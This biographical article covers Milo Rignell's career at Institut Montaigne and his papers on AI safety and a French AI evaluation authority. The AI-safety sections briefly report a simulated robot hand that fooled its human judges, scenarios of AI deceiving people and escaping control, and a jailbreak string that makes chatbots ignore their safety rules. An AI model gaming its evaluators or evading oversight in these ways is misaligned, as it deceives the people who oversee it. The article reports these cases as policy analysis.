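# Milo Rignell: education, work at Institut Montaigne and later career

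## Education, early work and first posts at Institut Montaigne, to 2022

Milo Rignell joined Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank that writes for the people who make and influence French policy, in 2018. He is now Head of Operations at LightOn, a French artificial intelligence (AI) company. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote two papers for the institute on advanced AI, one about investing in its safety and one about creating a French public authority for it. He came to the subject through an education start-up, school mathematics and a free online course.

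Almost everything public about his early career comes from his employer, Institut Montaigne. The fullest account is the profile on its website, *Milo Rignell*. The institute also issued two undated press sheets under the same title, one in English and one in French, which differ in some details.

### Institut Montaigne

Claude Bébéar, founder of the insurance group AXA, created the institute in late 2000. According to *Institut Montaigne* (Zignani, 2022), a profile for a European Union website on digital skills, he wanted an organisation wholly devoted to democracy and the public interest. The institute's first subjects included diversity, education, the welfare state and energy.

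Institut Montaigne is a non-profit association that takes only private money. *Le numérique pour réussir dès l'école primaire* (2016), its report on digital tools in primary schools, put the limit on any one contributor at 2% of the annual budget. By 2020 the institute gave the limit as 1.5% of €6.5 million, or a little under €100,000. A year later it had 206 member companies and a budget of €7.28 million, according to its activity report, *Analyser. Débattre. Agir* (2021). The limit stops any single company from dominating but does much less to restrain interests that most members share.

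Institut Montaigne addresses its work to public authorities, business and political figures, and citizens. Its working groups bring together company heads, senior civil servants and academics, and it says its weekly newsletter goes to 40,000 "decision-makers, experts and journalists". The French press usually calls it liberal, which in France means friendly to markets. Café pédagogique, a French education news site, has described the institute as very close to those in power and its review of President Emmanuel Macron's education policy as far from neutral. In the years covered here, it was one of the best-connected think tanks in France, but its standing has since slipped. Lanez (2025), in *La Convalescence sans fin de l'Institut Montaigne*, an article for the weekly L'Express, reported falling visibility and a run of departures.

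### Oxford, a start-up and a first think tank

Rignell has a degree in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) from the University of Oxford. PPE undergraduates study all three subjects in the first year, then either continue with all three or drop one. The course teaches argument and policy, with little or no computer science, so Rignell presumably learned what he knows about the technical side of AI later and elsewhere.

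In 2015 he co-founded an online education start-up. He also worked for what Institut Montaigne calls "a technology-orientated think tank". No biography names either organisation or dates the degree. The French press sheet omits the think tank and describes him as having "developed" the online education company, where the English version has "co-founded". Both jobs date from before 2018 and are known only from Institut Montaigne's later summary.

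### Two posts, two sets of titles

Rignell joined Institut Montaigne in 2018 as "Chief of Staff to the Director" and then became "Head of Innovation". The French versions of these titles, "chargé de mission auprès du Directeur" and "chargé de l'Innovation", sound more junior. A *chargé de mission* carries out a brief and is closer to a project officer or an adviser than to the person who runs a leader's office.

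Institut Montaigne's 2021 staff list supports the more modest reading of Rignell's titles. It uses "responsable" or "directeur" for the people who ran the programmes on Germany, Asia or health, but lists Rignell as "chargé de l'innovation". A colleague holds his old title of "chargée de mission auprès du Directeur", and another "chargée de mission" works in the Asia programme. This does not make the English titles false, since in a small organisation someone who works directly for the director may well do a chief of staff's job, and someone in charge of innovation does in a sense head it. But a reader who knows only the English profile will probably picture a higher rank than a French colleague would.

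The director was Laurent Bigorgne, who held the post from at least 2016 to at least 2021. It is unclear when Rignell moved from Bigorgne's office to innovation, but he had done so by February 2021.

Rignell's innovation projects were meant to "test and put into action" what the institute had proposed, in the words of the English press sheet, whereas most think tanks publish a proposal and hope that somebody adopts it. In its activity report for 2019, Institut Montaigne announced 2020 as "the year of innovation", with an AI course as the centrepiece. In the *Rapport d'activité 2020*, the director described action on the ground as a fundamental part of the institute's life, and gave the AI course and a mental health care project as examples.

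### Destination AI

The course, called Objectif IA in French, opened on 2 April 2020, in the first weeks of France's Covid lockdown. Institut Montaigne ran it with OpenClassrooms, an online school, and Fondation Abeona, which works on fairness in data science. It was free, needed no prior knowledge, took less than six hours and ended in a certificate. According to OpenClassrooms' partner page, *Institut Montaigne*, the course covers what AI is, its potential and risks, its effect on work, how an AI project runs, and an introduction to machine learning and deep learning.

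The idea came from Finland, where the University of Helsinki and the consultancy Reaktor launched a course called Elements of AI in May 2018, aiming to reach 1% of Finns by the end of the year. In October 2019 Macron set the same goal for France. Institut Montaigne's launch announcement, *L'IA pour tous, depuis chez soi* (2020), set a target of more than 650,000 people within the year, though ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported a target of at least 500,000. Companies and public bodies had promised to train 190,000 of their staff, including 25,000 at the post office, La Poste, but the announcement's headline wrongly described these people as already enrolled.

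Anna Choury, a specialist in the ethics of AI, and Benjamin Ejzenberg, a consultant and trainer, wrote the course under a scientific committee of twelve. Rignell worked on the institute's side. The clearest evidence of this is Institut Montaigne's *Dossier sur l'initiative Objectif IA* (2021), a February 2021 briefing that invites regional education authorities to spread the course and lists Rignell as the contact. By then 78 organisations had agreed to distribute it, including the national employment agency, several regions and universities, and many technology companies, such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft France and Amazon Web Services.

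The same briefing has the only detailed results. Ten months after the launch, 110,000 people had started Objectif IA and 67,000 had finished it, a completion rate of about 60%. That is far higher than the rate for Elements of AI, which its designers put at around 10%, but much of it may be due to one employer. The Gendarmerie, the French military police force, had put the course on its own training platform and promised to train 100,000 staff in two years. By late January 2021, 65,000 gendarmes had enrolled and 56,000 had their certificate. Institut Montaigne does not specify whether the overall totals include them. If they do, gendarmes earned more than four in five of the certificates, and only about 11,000 of the other 45,000 people finished. That is roughly 24%, which would still be a good rate for a free online course.

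Enrolment then grew steadily but fell well short of the plan. The institute and its partners counted 130,000 learners in March 2021 and 150,000 in April. Institut Montaigne's website now lists over 300,000, an undated figure that is less than half of what the institute had hoped for in a single year. An English version, Destination AI, came out in March 2021. *Entrez dans le monde de l'intelligence artificielle*, from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, offers an adaptation for Canada made with CIFAR's support. In 2022 the partners joined with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, on a new course in French and English, according to ActuIA's *Destination AI, a free online course to understand and demystify AI*.

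All of these numbers measure reach. The institute gave each partner organisation its own tracked link and reported back the clicks, enrolments and certificates. There seem to be no public data on whether people came away understanding AI better or thinking differently about it.

### The mathematics project

Institut Montaigne describes Rignell's other innovation project as "a research-based mathematics programme and app", made with the French charity Agir pour l'école. According to the English press sheet, it aimed to raise the level of mathematics in primary schools. The number of schools or children that took part does not appear to be public, nor does any measurement of whether pupils improved.

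The project fits what the institute had been asking for. The summary of its 2016 report on primary schools, *Le numérique pour réussir dès l'école primaire*, proposed a research-led foundation to test teaching methods, certify the good ones and spread them. An app built on research and tried in schools looks like a small version of that idea, though the institute never draws the connection. The report called for evaluation before wide use, so by its standard the missing results are a real gap.

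Café pédagogique reports that Jean-Michel Blanquer had links to Institut Montaigne before he became education minister in 2017, and that he had been a member of both the institute and Agir pour l'école. It criticises the two organisations, not Rignell, but the links suggest that the project had easier access to the ministry than most charities could have expected.

### Writing about AI in 2021

Rignell's earliest listed article for Institut Montaigne, in May 2020, was about Britain's response to the coronavirus. He began working on AI for the institute the following year, through the course.

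Rignell wrote his first English article on the subject, *Destination AI* (March 2021), with Tanya Perelmuter of Fondation Abeona to mark the English launch. They argue that everyone should learn the basics of AI to make good use of it, hold it to account, and perhaps find a career in it. Their most concrete examples concern accountability, such as a job applicant who wants to contest an algorithm's recommendation, or a patient whose medical history ends up with an employer. They also briefly raise a concern about systems that pursue objectives "not truly aligned with the public interest", meaning feeds that promote clickable and divisive content. They try to calm larger fears, writing that people should understand "that algorithms will not take control of our lives" and that fear comes from ignorance.

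A month later the European Commission proposed what became the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Within the week, Rignell and Georgina Wright, who ran the institute's Europe programme, responded in *The EU Must Do More to Foster Trust in AI* (2021). They contrasted the Chinese and American strategies, which aim at technological leadership, with the Commission's goal of making Europe "the global hub for trustworthy AI". They thought the Commission was right to take AI seriously, but warned that strict rules might send developers elsewhere, for instance to the United States. They also argued that rules alone would not make people trust AI, because citizens need to know "what AI is, how it works, what it can and cannot do".

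The second objection, the one Rignell and Wright cared about, is weaker than it looks. They proposed public education as the remedy, with the institute's own course as an example, but had no evidence that people who take such a course trust AI more. They might well trust it less, because somebody who learns how a hiring algorithm picks up bias from old data has good reason to be warier of the next one. Rignell and Wright half acknowledge this when they hope that education will speed up the adoption of AI and also increase scrutiny of it, but they do not consider that the two could conflict. Their Finnish example is also shaky. They wrote that the course there had "trained well over 1% of the Finnish population", but the institute's briefing two months earlier had noted that the Finnish enrolment figures covered learners all over the world, and that only about a tenth of them finished.

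*On the European Path to Artificial Intelligence* (August 2021), which Rignell wrote alone, is the most substantial of his three English articles on AI that year. He starts from the Commission's two stated aims, excellence and trust, and concedes that Europe is behind on excellence. Of the 25 institutions with the most papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI research conference, 18 were American and none was a European company. Europe trained nearly a fifth of the best researchers but then lost more than half of them. Computing power was the other problem. OpenAI's GPT language models had grown in two years from 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to nearly 175 billion, and Rignell cites an estimate that training the largest cost about $10 million.

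He thought Europe could lead on trust. It was regulating first, so global companies might adopt its rules everywhere, or other governments might copy them, as had happened with its data protection law. Europeans were also known for being demanding about new technology, which would help the rules work as long as those demands were well informed. He cited conspiracy theories about 5G phone networks as a warning of what happens when they are not. For this reason he again brought up Destination AI.

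Rignell argued that a well-designed framework for AI was needed to protect fundamental values and "to prevent potentially cataclysmic accidents". He did not explain what such an accident would be or how rules would prevent it, and the article moves straight on to regulation and public opinion. The remark is not quite an early statement on AI safety, but it is noticeably less reassuring than the position of five months before. In his 2023 paper he returned to the belief that Europe could make up in trustworthiness what it lacked in capability, this time with safety at the centre.

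Rignell was not yet writing mainly about AI. Between September 2021 and June 2022 he published five articles on investment in Europe, covering unlisted companies, the choice of investors, sustainable finance and long-term strategy. In the whole of 2021 he published four on AI and algorithms: the three English articles and *Vivre au temps des algorithmes* ("Living in the age of algorithms"), which the English press sheet lists under its French title. Théophile Lenoir ran the institute's digital programme for much of 2021 but had left that post by the time the year's activity report came out. Rignell took over the institute's work on digital policy in 2022.

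## Head of digital and AI policy at Institut Montaigne, from 2022

In his new post, Rignell led work on digital policy and new technologies in France and Europe. Institut Montaigne says this work covered cybersecurity, funding, the supply of tech workers "and in particular safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The institute gives only the year he started.

His English title was "Project Manager and Resident Fellow - Emerging Technologies". Institut Montaigne's French press sheet has "responsable de projets" and "expert résident". The institute reserved the word *responsable* for people who ran things, so this was a step up from "chargé de l'innovation". The grander phrase, "Head of Institut Montaigne's work on AI and digital policy", comes from the profile now on the institute's website. It is a fair description of the job, but the institute's publications of May and June 2023 list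 him as a project manager.

Rignell was a resident fellow at Institut Montaigne in 2023, which was a full-time staff job, and is now a non-resident fellow, which is an outside affiliation. According to the institute's 2024 brochure, *France’s leading independent and nonpartisan think tank*, the institute had 40 full-time staff and 30 non-resident experts. The non-residents contribute to projects, write, and represent the institute in public, but usually have a career elsewhere. One is a lawyer at the Paris Bar, and another set up a consulting firm after years in public service.

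### Who wrote the reports

The profile lists four reports from Rignell's period in charge, on tech talent, cybersecurity, blockchain and digital infrastructure. He led the programme they belong to, but he did not write them himself, as he did his two papers on advanced AI, which the institute attributes to him personally.

For a large study, Institut Montaigne sets up a working group under two or three chairs, often company executives, and interviews dozens of people. Rapporteurs usually draft the text. Rignell was an ordinary member of the working groups for the studies on talent, cybersecurity and infrastructure, not a chair or rapporteur. Each study ends with a notice that the people it lists and their employers are not bound by its opinions, so quoting these texts as Rignell's own views would be a mistake.

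He published fewer short articles of his own once he had the job. The profile lists only one after June 2022, a July 2023 article on AI and global governance. But the institute published his first AI paper and three of the four collective studies between April and June 2023.

### Tech talent

Institut Montaigne published *Mobiliser et former les talents du numérique* in May 2023 as a policy paper, its format for practical recommendations on a single issue. Its chairs were Olivier Burger, a former head of human resources at the payments company Worldline; Alain Conrard, head of the software group Prodware; and Béatrice Kosowski, president of IBM France. Rignell and two research assistants were the only institute staff among the eleven other members, and no rapporteur is named, so he probably contributed more to this text than to the others.

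In 2022 France had 945,000 jobs in the core digital occupations, which design, build and maintain digital products. About 85,000 of them were vacant. In cybersecurity, employers had filled only a quarter of the posts they advertised in 2021. The working group expected 1.6 million core digital jobs by 2030 and calculated that France would have to train 845,000 people between 2023 and 2030. In 2022 only 70,000 people entered these occupations, 40,000 from education and 30,000 through retraining. The yearly total would have to reach 130,000 by 2030, and the group wanted 75,000 of these people to come from education and 55,000 through retraining.

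The forecast is less solid than it looks. It is the middle one of three scenarios, each of which extends a growth rate to 2030. Growth of 6.4% a year, the average from 2017 to 2022, gives 1.6 million jobs. The ten-year average of 3.1% gives 1.2 million, and an accelerated rate of 9.7% gives 2 million. The slow scenario adds about 255,000 jobs and the middle one about 655,000, so the case for doubling training depends heavily on growth continuing at its 2017 to 2022 rate. The official data stopped in 2017. For later years the institute used the growth in staff at companies belonging to Numeum, the industry's trade body, on whose board Kosowski sat. The group disclosed this and called its figures approximate orders of magnitude.

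The paper also said that AI could automate some digital skills, especially writing code, but did not treat this as a reason to doubt the target. A forecast that extrapolates from past growth cannot account for such a change. AI has since become much better at programming, and this part of the paper has aged worst.

The group argued that too few people choose these careers, partly because they see them as complicated and male. Its twelve proposals included a national campaign to attract "hidden talents", especially women. By 2026, schools would teach digital skills as a proper subject from the age of about 12, and every general *lycée* would offer the computer science option from 2025. Every undergraduate course would include at least 50 to 60 hours of digital training. For adults, the group proposed faster accreditation of new courses and a single point of contact at the national employment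 agency for companies willing to run retraining schemes. The government would review each year which jobs and skills the country needs.

Le Figaro (2023) reported the forecast and the campaign, and quoted Burger on how poorly the public understands these jobs.

### Cybersecurity for small organisations

A month later the institute published *Cybersécurité* (2023), on the cybersecurity of small firms, local councils and hospitals. It is a report, a longer format for collective work on long-term solutions. Gérôme Billois of the consultancy Wavestone and Olivier Vallet, head of La Poste's digital subsidiary Docaposte, chaired the group that produced it. The rapporteurs were Jean-Baptiste Fontenille, another resident fellow, and Godefroy Galas of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

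The group argued that the state had concentrated on protecting large companies and critical services, so criminals had moved to easier targets. It estimated that ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, had already hit one local authority in ten and cost firms with fewer than 50 employees over €720 million a year. Attacks can stop councils from making welfare payments and put hospitals' diagnostic machines out of use.

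The most alarming figure, which the group took from the government, is that half of small and medium-sized firms go bankrupt within 18 months of a cyberattack. It needs to be read with care, because some of those firms would have failed anyway, and badly run firms are probably easier to attack. The back cover repeats the figure without the 18-month limit.

To prepare its recommendations, the group held about ten workshops with an association of mid-sized companies and the Gendarmerie. It then tested its ideas with companies, councils and a regional centre that responds to cyberattacks. Most people it interviewed knew about the threat and wanted to act but did not know where to begin or whom to ask.

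This produced a dilemma about compulsion. The urgency of the threat favoured legal obligations, while small organisations that felt helpless needed guidance first. The group proposed to begin with help and incentives, then let new European rules impose a minimum, and consider stronger obligations later for those who still refused. Among the ten recommendations that Institut Montaigne summarises are:

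- a common method for diagnosing an organisation's security, with badges to mark its progress
- a yearly cyber drill for all staff, on the model of a fire drill
- a digital security adviser for every mayor or company head
- warnings from telecoms operators when they see suspicious traffic
- one shared database for reporting attacks

The group estimated the cost at about €100 million a year, including subsidies for shared services. That is much less than the damage it estimated, though it did not show how much of the damage the money would prevent. The chairs knew the subject well, but their companies sell the kind of help that the group wanted small organisations to buy.

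### Blockchain

Institut Montaigne's *Blockchain* (2023), also from June and subtitled "Consolider nos atouts" ("consolidating our strengths"), is about a technology for keeping a shared record that no participant can alter alone. The summary lists four main uses: making payments at any hour and at lower cost; programming loans, derivatives or insurance contracts to run without a bank as intermediary; guaranteeing someone's identity and credentials; and tracing a product from its origin through each stage of processing. The subject is not closely related to Rignell's main interest, and the profile is the source for his connection with the report.

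### Digital infrastructure

The fourth report, Institut Montaigne's *Infrastructures numériques* (March 2025), complicates the profile's account because Rignell had left the staff when it appeared. It lists him as a member of the working group and as a reviewer, both times as director of operations at LightOn. Louise Frion, project manager for new technology at the institute, was the institute's rapporteur. Nicolas Guérin of the telecoms company Orange, Gérard Memmi of the engineering school Télécom Paris and Nicolas Bohy of the IT services company Kyndryl chaired the group.

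Rignell may well have started the project before he left. The report thanks Philippe Roncati for taking part in the group throughout the project and notes that he ran Kyndryl's French business until March 2024, which suggests the project began around then. But Rignell contributed to the published text as an outsider, from a company that builds AI and has an interest in France having more computing power.

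The report appeared a month after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where France announced €109 billion of investment and the European Union €200 billion. The working group argued that money alone would not give Europe control of its infrastructure. It said that American and Chinese companies already dominated cloud computing and that Europe should pick areas where it could still lead. The group saw the most promise in edge computing, which processes data close to where people and machines produce it instead of in a distant data centre.

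Its nine recommendations include adding six supercomputers, each able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Without new investment, the group warned, Europe's share of the world's supercomputing power could fall from 19% in 2026 to 5% in 2030. The group also wanted the state to plan the electricity supply for data centres, because the first-come, first-served system let speculators reserve grid connections they did not intend to use. It also recommended loosening European rules so that telecoms companies could merge, on the grounds that Europe had 60 operators and the United States four.

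The call for mergers would suit Orange, whose general secretary was one of the chairs. Staff of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft reviewed the text, although the report is largely about depending less on such companies. The group had trouble following its own advice to concentrate, as its broad list of critical uses includes health, defence, chemistry, aviation, space launchers, transport and finance.

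### Speaking for the institute

Institut Montaigne made Rignell available to journalists in English and French to discuss a dozen questions, half on digital policy and half on AI. The digital policy questions ranged from Europe's place in global competition to how companies and local councils could defend themselves against cyberattacks. The AI questions included large models "such as Chat GPT", regulation and the role companies should play in it, and how to develop safe and trustworthy systems.

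The press sheets with these questions are undated, but they mention ChatGPT, so they date from after November 2022. They list none of his work from 2023, which suggests that the institute wrote them before summer 2023. However, they include only short articles, so they might have left out the policy papers anyway.

In the 2024 brochure, a short text over Rignell's name gives his work as an example of the institute's influence. It says the AI Act "incorporates key recommendations from Institut Montaigne", particularly on high-risk systems. This is unconvincing, because the rules for high-risk systems were already central to the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021, two years before his paper. The text also calls the law a directive and dates its adoption to the summer of 2023. The AI Act is a regulation and was passed in 2024; in the summer of 2023, the European Parliament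 settled its negotiating position. Rignell had written about the Commission's proposal in the week it came out and would surely have known most of this, so whoever put the brochure together may have chosen the wording.

### Leaving the staff

Institut Montaigne has not announced when Rignell left. It still listed him as a project manager and resident fellow in its January 2024 paper on a French AI authority. The brochure, which was online by 22 October 2024, lists him as a non-resident fellow, with the title "Fellow, AI & Emerging Technologies", and no longer as a member of the permanent team. He therefore probably left between January and October 2024, assuming the institute kept both lists up to date. The press sheets do not help date his departure, since they stayed online with his old title.

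The brochure already lists Frion as project manager for new technology, in effect Rignell's old title. She had served with him on the tech talent group in 2023, when she was still the co-founder of a company. Former staff often became outside fellows, as Rignell had. Fontenille, the cybersecurity rapporteur, and Théophile Lenoir, Rignell's predecessor, had also done so by then. The June 2025 version of Institut Montaigne's *Our experts* still lists Rignell as a fellow for AI and emerging technologies.

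## Two policy papers on advanced AI, 2023 and 2024

Institut Montaigne published Rignell's two papers on advanced AI. *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (April 2023), published five months after ChatGPT's release, argues that France and Europe should invest in AI safety. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (January 2024) is narrower and calls for a public body to test AI models. These two papers contain most of what he has published on the risks of AI.

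### Why advanced AI can fail

Rignell began the 2023 paper by describing companies' shift from building AI that did one job, such as reading medical scans or playing chess, to building general-purpose AI that does many. His examples of the newer kind were ChatGPT and Google DeepMind's Gato, which could perform more than 600 tasks, from conversation to moving a robot arm. Other companies can adapt such a model for their own products, so a flaw in it may turn up in all those products.

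These systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. Rignell illustrated the danger with software for diagnosing skin cancer. Photographs of malignant tumours more often included a ruler for measuring the tumour, and the software learned to look for the ruler. That worked on the training photographs but would have caused many wrong diagnoses in use. Because the inner workings of such a system are hard to interpret, its designers could easily have missed the mistake.

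Following CSET, an American think tank, he divided AI safety into three problems. The first is robustness, which means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. A few felt-pen marks on a stop sign, for example, can prevent a car's software from recognising it. The second is explainability, which lets people check how a system reaches its answers. The third, specification or alignment, is giving a system the goal that people mean. Amazon once asked an algorithm to find applicants who resembled its past recruits, and the algorithm learned to reject women. In a 2017 experiment, human judges rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the viewer, which fooled the judges into thinking it had grasped the ball.

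A badly specified goal does more harm as systems gain autonomy, and someone also has to decide what the right goal is. Rignell compared this to elections. Germany and Britain both turn voters' preferences into a parliament, but their voting systems produce very different ones. Similarly, a developer can write a list of principles, ask people to rate a model's answers, or have the model infer goals from an expert's behaviour, and each method gives the system different values. He thought researchers had barely begun to study this choice. This is the most original part of the paper, and perhaps the one that owes most to his degree in philosophy and politics.

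Rignell compared AI to nuclear physics because both could bring progress and catastrophe, but he thought AI much easier to misuse, since turning a drug-discovery model towards poisons costs far less than diverting a uranium enrichment plant. In March 2021, by contrast, he and Perelmuter had assured readers that algorithms would not take control of their lives. He now cited a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI would be extremely bad for humanity, up to and including extinction.

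The same survey, of 738 researchers, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform the median human at more than 90% of tasks by 2059. Rignell added that experts had so far greatly underestimated the pace, since every milestone AI had reached had come earlier than they predicted in 2016. That comparison is unfair to the experts because it counts only the milestones AI had already reached, which leaves out any forecast that proved too optimistic. But he was right to suspect that 2059 was too cautious. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

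### Safety as Europe's way to stand out

In 2021 private investment in AI came to about $53 billion in the United States, $17 billion in China and $6 billion in the European Union. Rignell thought Europe could hardly close this gap by spending, so it should compete on "safe and trustworthy" AI.

Rignell's argument depends on the claim that making AI models larger does not make them safer. Larger models do better on most tests, but a 2021 study had found that they were not more truthful. Europe's shortage of chips and data matters less if reliability depends more on new ideas. Europe was also about to pass the AI Act, which would apply to foreign companies selling there, and was writing the accompanying technical standards. It had manufacturers used to certifying aircraft and trains. France had put nearly €100 million into trustworthy AI for critical systems, and its public supercomputer had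 trained Bloom, a large language model. Rignell also expected a clear commitment to safety to attract researchers who felt that their employers cared more about performance.

The paper itself contains much of the evidence against this conclusion. According to an annex, North America was also at the forefront of most safety research, producing 75% of the papers at a leading conference on fairness and transparency in 2021, against 17% for Europe and Central Asia. Much of the work on alignment was being done at Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, an American company founded to work on safe AI, had raised over $700 million in less than a year.

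Europe did have experience of making planes and power stations safe, but it is doubtful how much of that carries over to a chatbot. Testing and incident reporting probably do. Formal methods, a French strength that Rignell emphasised, are harder to carry over. Engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification, which works for braking software because they can write down what the brakes should do. Nobody can yet write down everything a general-purpose assistant should do, which is the alignment problem Rignell had described.

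Rignell also conceded that safe models cost more, take longer to build and need extra innovation, so competition works against them. He proposed regulation as a remedy, because careless companies can no longer undercut careful ones if everyone who sells in Europe has to meet the same requirements. An agreement with the United States would extend this to the American market. This removes a disadvantage for careful companies, but it does not give European companies an advantage over American ones, because a richer American company can meet the same standard.

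Rignell had a better answer, which was that safety work can improve the product. Much of the recent progress of ChatGPT and GPT-4 came from training on human ratings, a method for making models do what people want. But it was OpenAI that profited. The paper's subtitle calls safe AI "a European imperative, a French opportunity", and Rignell makes a much stronger case for the imperative than for the opportunity.

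### What he recommended in 2023

Rignell's two objectives were to make France a world leader in research on the safety of general-purpose AI, and to establish European rules for these systems and encourage other countries to adopt them. He made ten recommendations, six on research and four on regulation.

The largest French project was a €100 million programme to build safe general-purpose AI. Public and private partners would pool their staff in a body with its own legal status, under a director chosen regardless of nationality and free from political interference. Rignell wanted the programme to lead to one or two companies that could compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sum looks far too small for that, since it was roughly a seventh of what Anthropic had just raised, but he called it a first stage and wanted other funders to follow. He also wanted France to promise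 foreign researchers that it would not push performance beyond the state of the art, which a company could hardly do for long while competing with OpenAI.

The research centre on human preferences is a better match for its budget of €50 million to €100 million, because the field was young and much of the work doesn't need a giant computer. The centre would bring together economists, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers to study what people want and how to express it in a form machines can use. The École normale supérieure, an elite university in Paris, or one of France's AI institutes could coordinate it.

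Rignell also proposed a European research project of about €1 billion and two standard tests, one for the general abilities of AI systems and one for their trustworthiness. Under his proposals, AI courses would receive public money only if they included a module on safety. He noted that a French student association, EffiSciences, was already training people in the subject, and that several of them had gone abroad because France had no openings for them. The paper misstates the budget of an existing European partnership on AI and robotics as €2,600 billion, about the size of the French economy, instead of €2.6 billion.

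Rignell wanted the AI Act to cover every general-purpose system whatever its intended use, and to apply its "high-risk" obligations to them as far as possible. Developers would first have to test their systems' capabilities, which they often could not predict. The milder law that the EU agreed in December 2023 requires transparency about all general-purpose models, but risk evaluation only for those that pose "systemic" risks, mainly the very largest. Rignell also suggested a G20 agreement to ban AI "not aligned with human interests", and perhaps a treaty later. He left the definition of that phrase to future technical work, and without a definition it is hard to see what governments could agree to ban.

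A mock audit was one of the less expensive ideas that still look sound. The future French regulator would take companies through the AI Act's checks before the law applied. Because failing would carry no penalty, auditors could be strict, and companies would find out what they lacked. Rignell also thought the auditors were far from ready and had no standard method, and the exercise would have exposed those weaknesses too.

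The other idea was a public database of AI failures, modelled on civil aviation. Aviation workers must report certain kinds of incident and may report others, and the authorities expect them to analyse the causes as well as describe what happened. For AI, Rignell suggested protecting companies' commercial secrets to encourage reporting, or making reporting compulsory for some incidents. The regulator would start the database in France, and a European body could take it over. Both ideas would be useful even if Europe never became a leader in safe AI.

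### Why evaluate, with or without rules

Britain held the first world summit on AI safety in November 2023, four months after Rignell's article on global governance. At the summit, 28 countries agreed to identify the risks of AI and base their policies on them. Britain, the United States and Singapore then announced bodies to test advanced models. In January 2024 Rignell wrote that France, which was to host a later summit, had fallen behind.

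By then Britain and the United States were concentrating on testing the most advanced models, without binding limits on what companies could release, while the EU and China preferred binding rules. Rignell argued that both approaches need testing, so that governments without strict rules can tell when a risk has become unacceptable and they have to step in, and governments with rules can see how to update them as the technology changes.

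He also saw evaluation as a way to slow the race to release new models. No company or country wants to spend months checking a model while its rivals release theirs. If several governments test each model before release, its developer has a reason to take more care, and a bad result brings international pressure. This argument is plausible, but it depends on companies giving governments access and acting on the results. The British summit produced a voluntary agreement under which eight companies would let ten countries test their models.

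Testing general-purpose AI is also difficult in itself. Rignell described how industries such as aviation and medicine manage risk. They decide what level is unacceptable, list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each failure is, reduce the worst risks and keep monitoring. An independent body should check the result, so that companies do not assess themselves. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody can list everything that could go wrong. At the time, Anthropic was the only company to have published a detailed policy for increasingly capable models, and it had chosen its own thresholds.

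Rignell's 2024 paper describes AI abilities as they were at the time, and its summary exaggerates one of them. The summary puts GPT-4's "IQ" above that of 80% to 99% of the population. According to the main text, these figures come from the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study, and compare GPT-4 only with people who took the test.

### Two kinds of risk and a bitter debate

Rignell divided the risks into societal and security ones. The societal risks, most of them already visible, were discrimination, false information, energy use, effects on jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies. The security risks were emerging and could be catastrophic. They came from models that might help design weapons, hack computers, improve themselves or deceive people. A system with all of these abilities might spread online like a computer virus and escape human control.

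He said that the models of the day posed no "existential" risk to humanity, but he was concerned that models' abilities were growing quickly while safeguards were weak. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had shown that adding a certain string of characters to a request could make almost any large chatbot ignore its safety rules, and they knew of no robust fix.

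In 2023 people worried about one kind of risk often accused those worried about the other of diverting attention and money. Rignell traced the quarrel to two disagreements. The first was about timing. Some people thought that AI more capable than humans could arrive within two to ten years, and that even the possibility justified serious concern, while others expected it to take decades or to pose little danger. The second was about how much future generations matter. On this point he gave a fair account of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and of its growing interest in the long-term future.

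The second disagreement explains less of the dispute than he suggests. If dangerous AI could arrive within ten years, most of its victims would be people alive today, and nobody needs a theory about future generations to care about them. Disagreement about the timing and likelihood of the danger probably explains most of the dispute.

Rignell identified a third group, which cared mainly about which country or company would lead in AI. He also reported the suspicion that AI companies talked about catastrophe to get rules that only they could afford to follow, or to persuade governments to let them regulate themselves, but replied that several independent scientists were sincerely worried. He considered all of these concerns legitimate and wanted policies that addressed each of them. This position does not settle what to do when those policies compete for the same budget.

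### A centre first, then an authority

Passing a law takes time, so Rignell proposed to start with an evaluation centre in the first half of 2024. It would have three missions:

- testing the most advanced models, together with French researchers and the safety institutes of other countries
- coordinating France's part in writing European and international standards for AI
- helping AI companies to manage risk and comply with the AI Act, and paying for some of that work

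He suggested basing the centre at LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, which already had about fifteen people evaluating AI. It would need at least ten full-time staff for its work with companies and another 40 to 50 for testing. He put the British institute's budget at £100 million a year.

In a second stage, a law would turn the centre into an independent authority. It would keep its three missions and also become a regulator, supervising general-purpose systems directly and helping existing regulators supervise other systems. Rignell thought it had to be independent, rather than an agency under the government like the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, because governments also want to lead in AI and might play down the risks if safety slowed them down.

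His example was nuclear safety, where France had a regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate expert institute with €288 million. He concluded that most of the money should go to research and testing, though he admitted the comparison with AI was limited. France merged the two nuclear bodies in January 2025.

The plan has a conflict of interest that Rignell did not address. He wrote that the help with compliance would give French companies a financial and regulatory advantage over large foreign ones. The same staff would therefore promote French AI companies, judge their products and later regulate them. His worry that governments might go easy on AI for the sake of national success applies equally to an authority with this mission.

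Rignell consulted widely for the paper. The people he thanks include Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for work on AI safety, as well as France's national coordinator for AI, an adviser to President Macron, and Igor Carron of LightOn, the company Rignell later joined.

### What France has in 2026

On 31 January 2025, a year after the paper, France launched a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA. According to LNE (2025), its four members are LNE itself, ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Rignell had proposed roles for the first three in his centre. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* describes INESIA's mission as bringing together existing national bodies, which Rignell had also proposed for the first stage of his centre.

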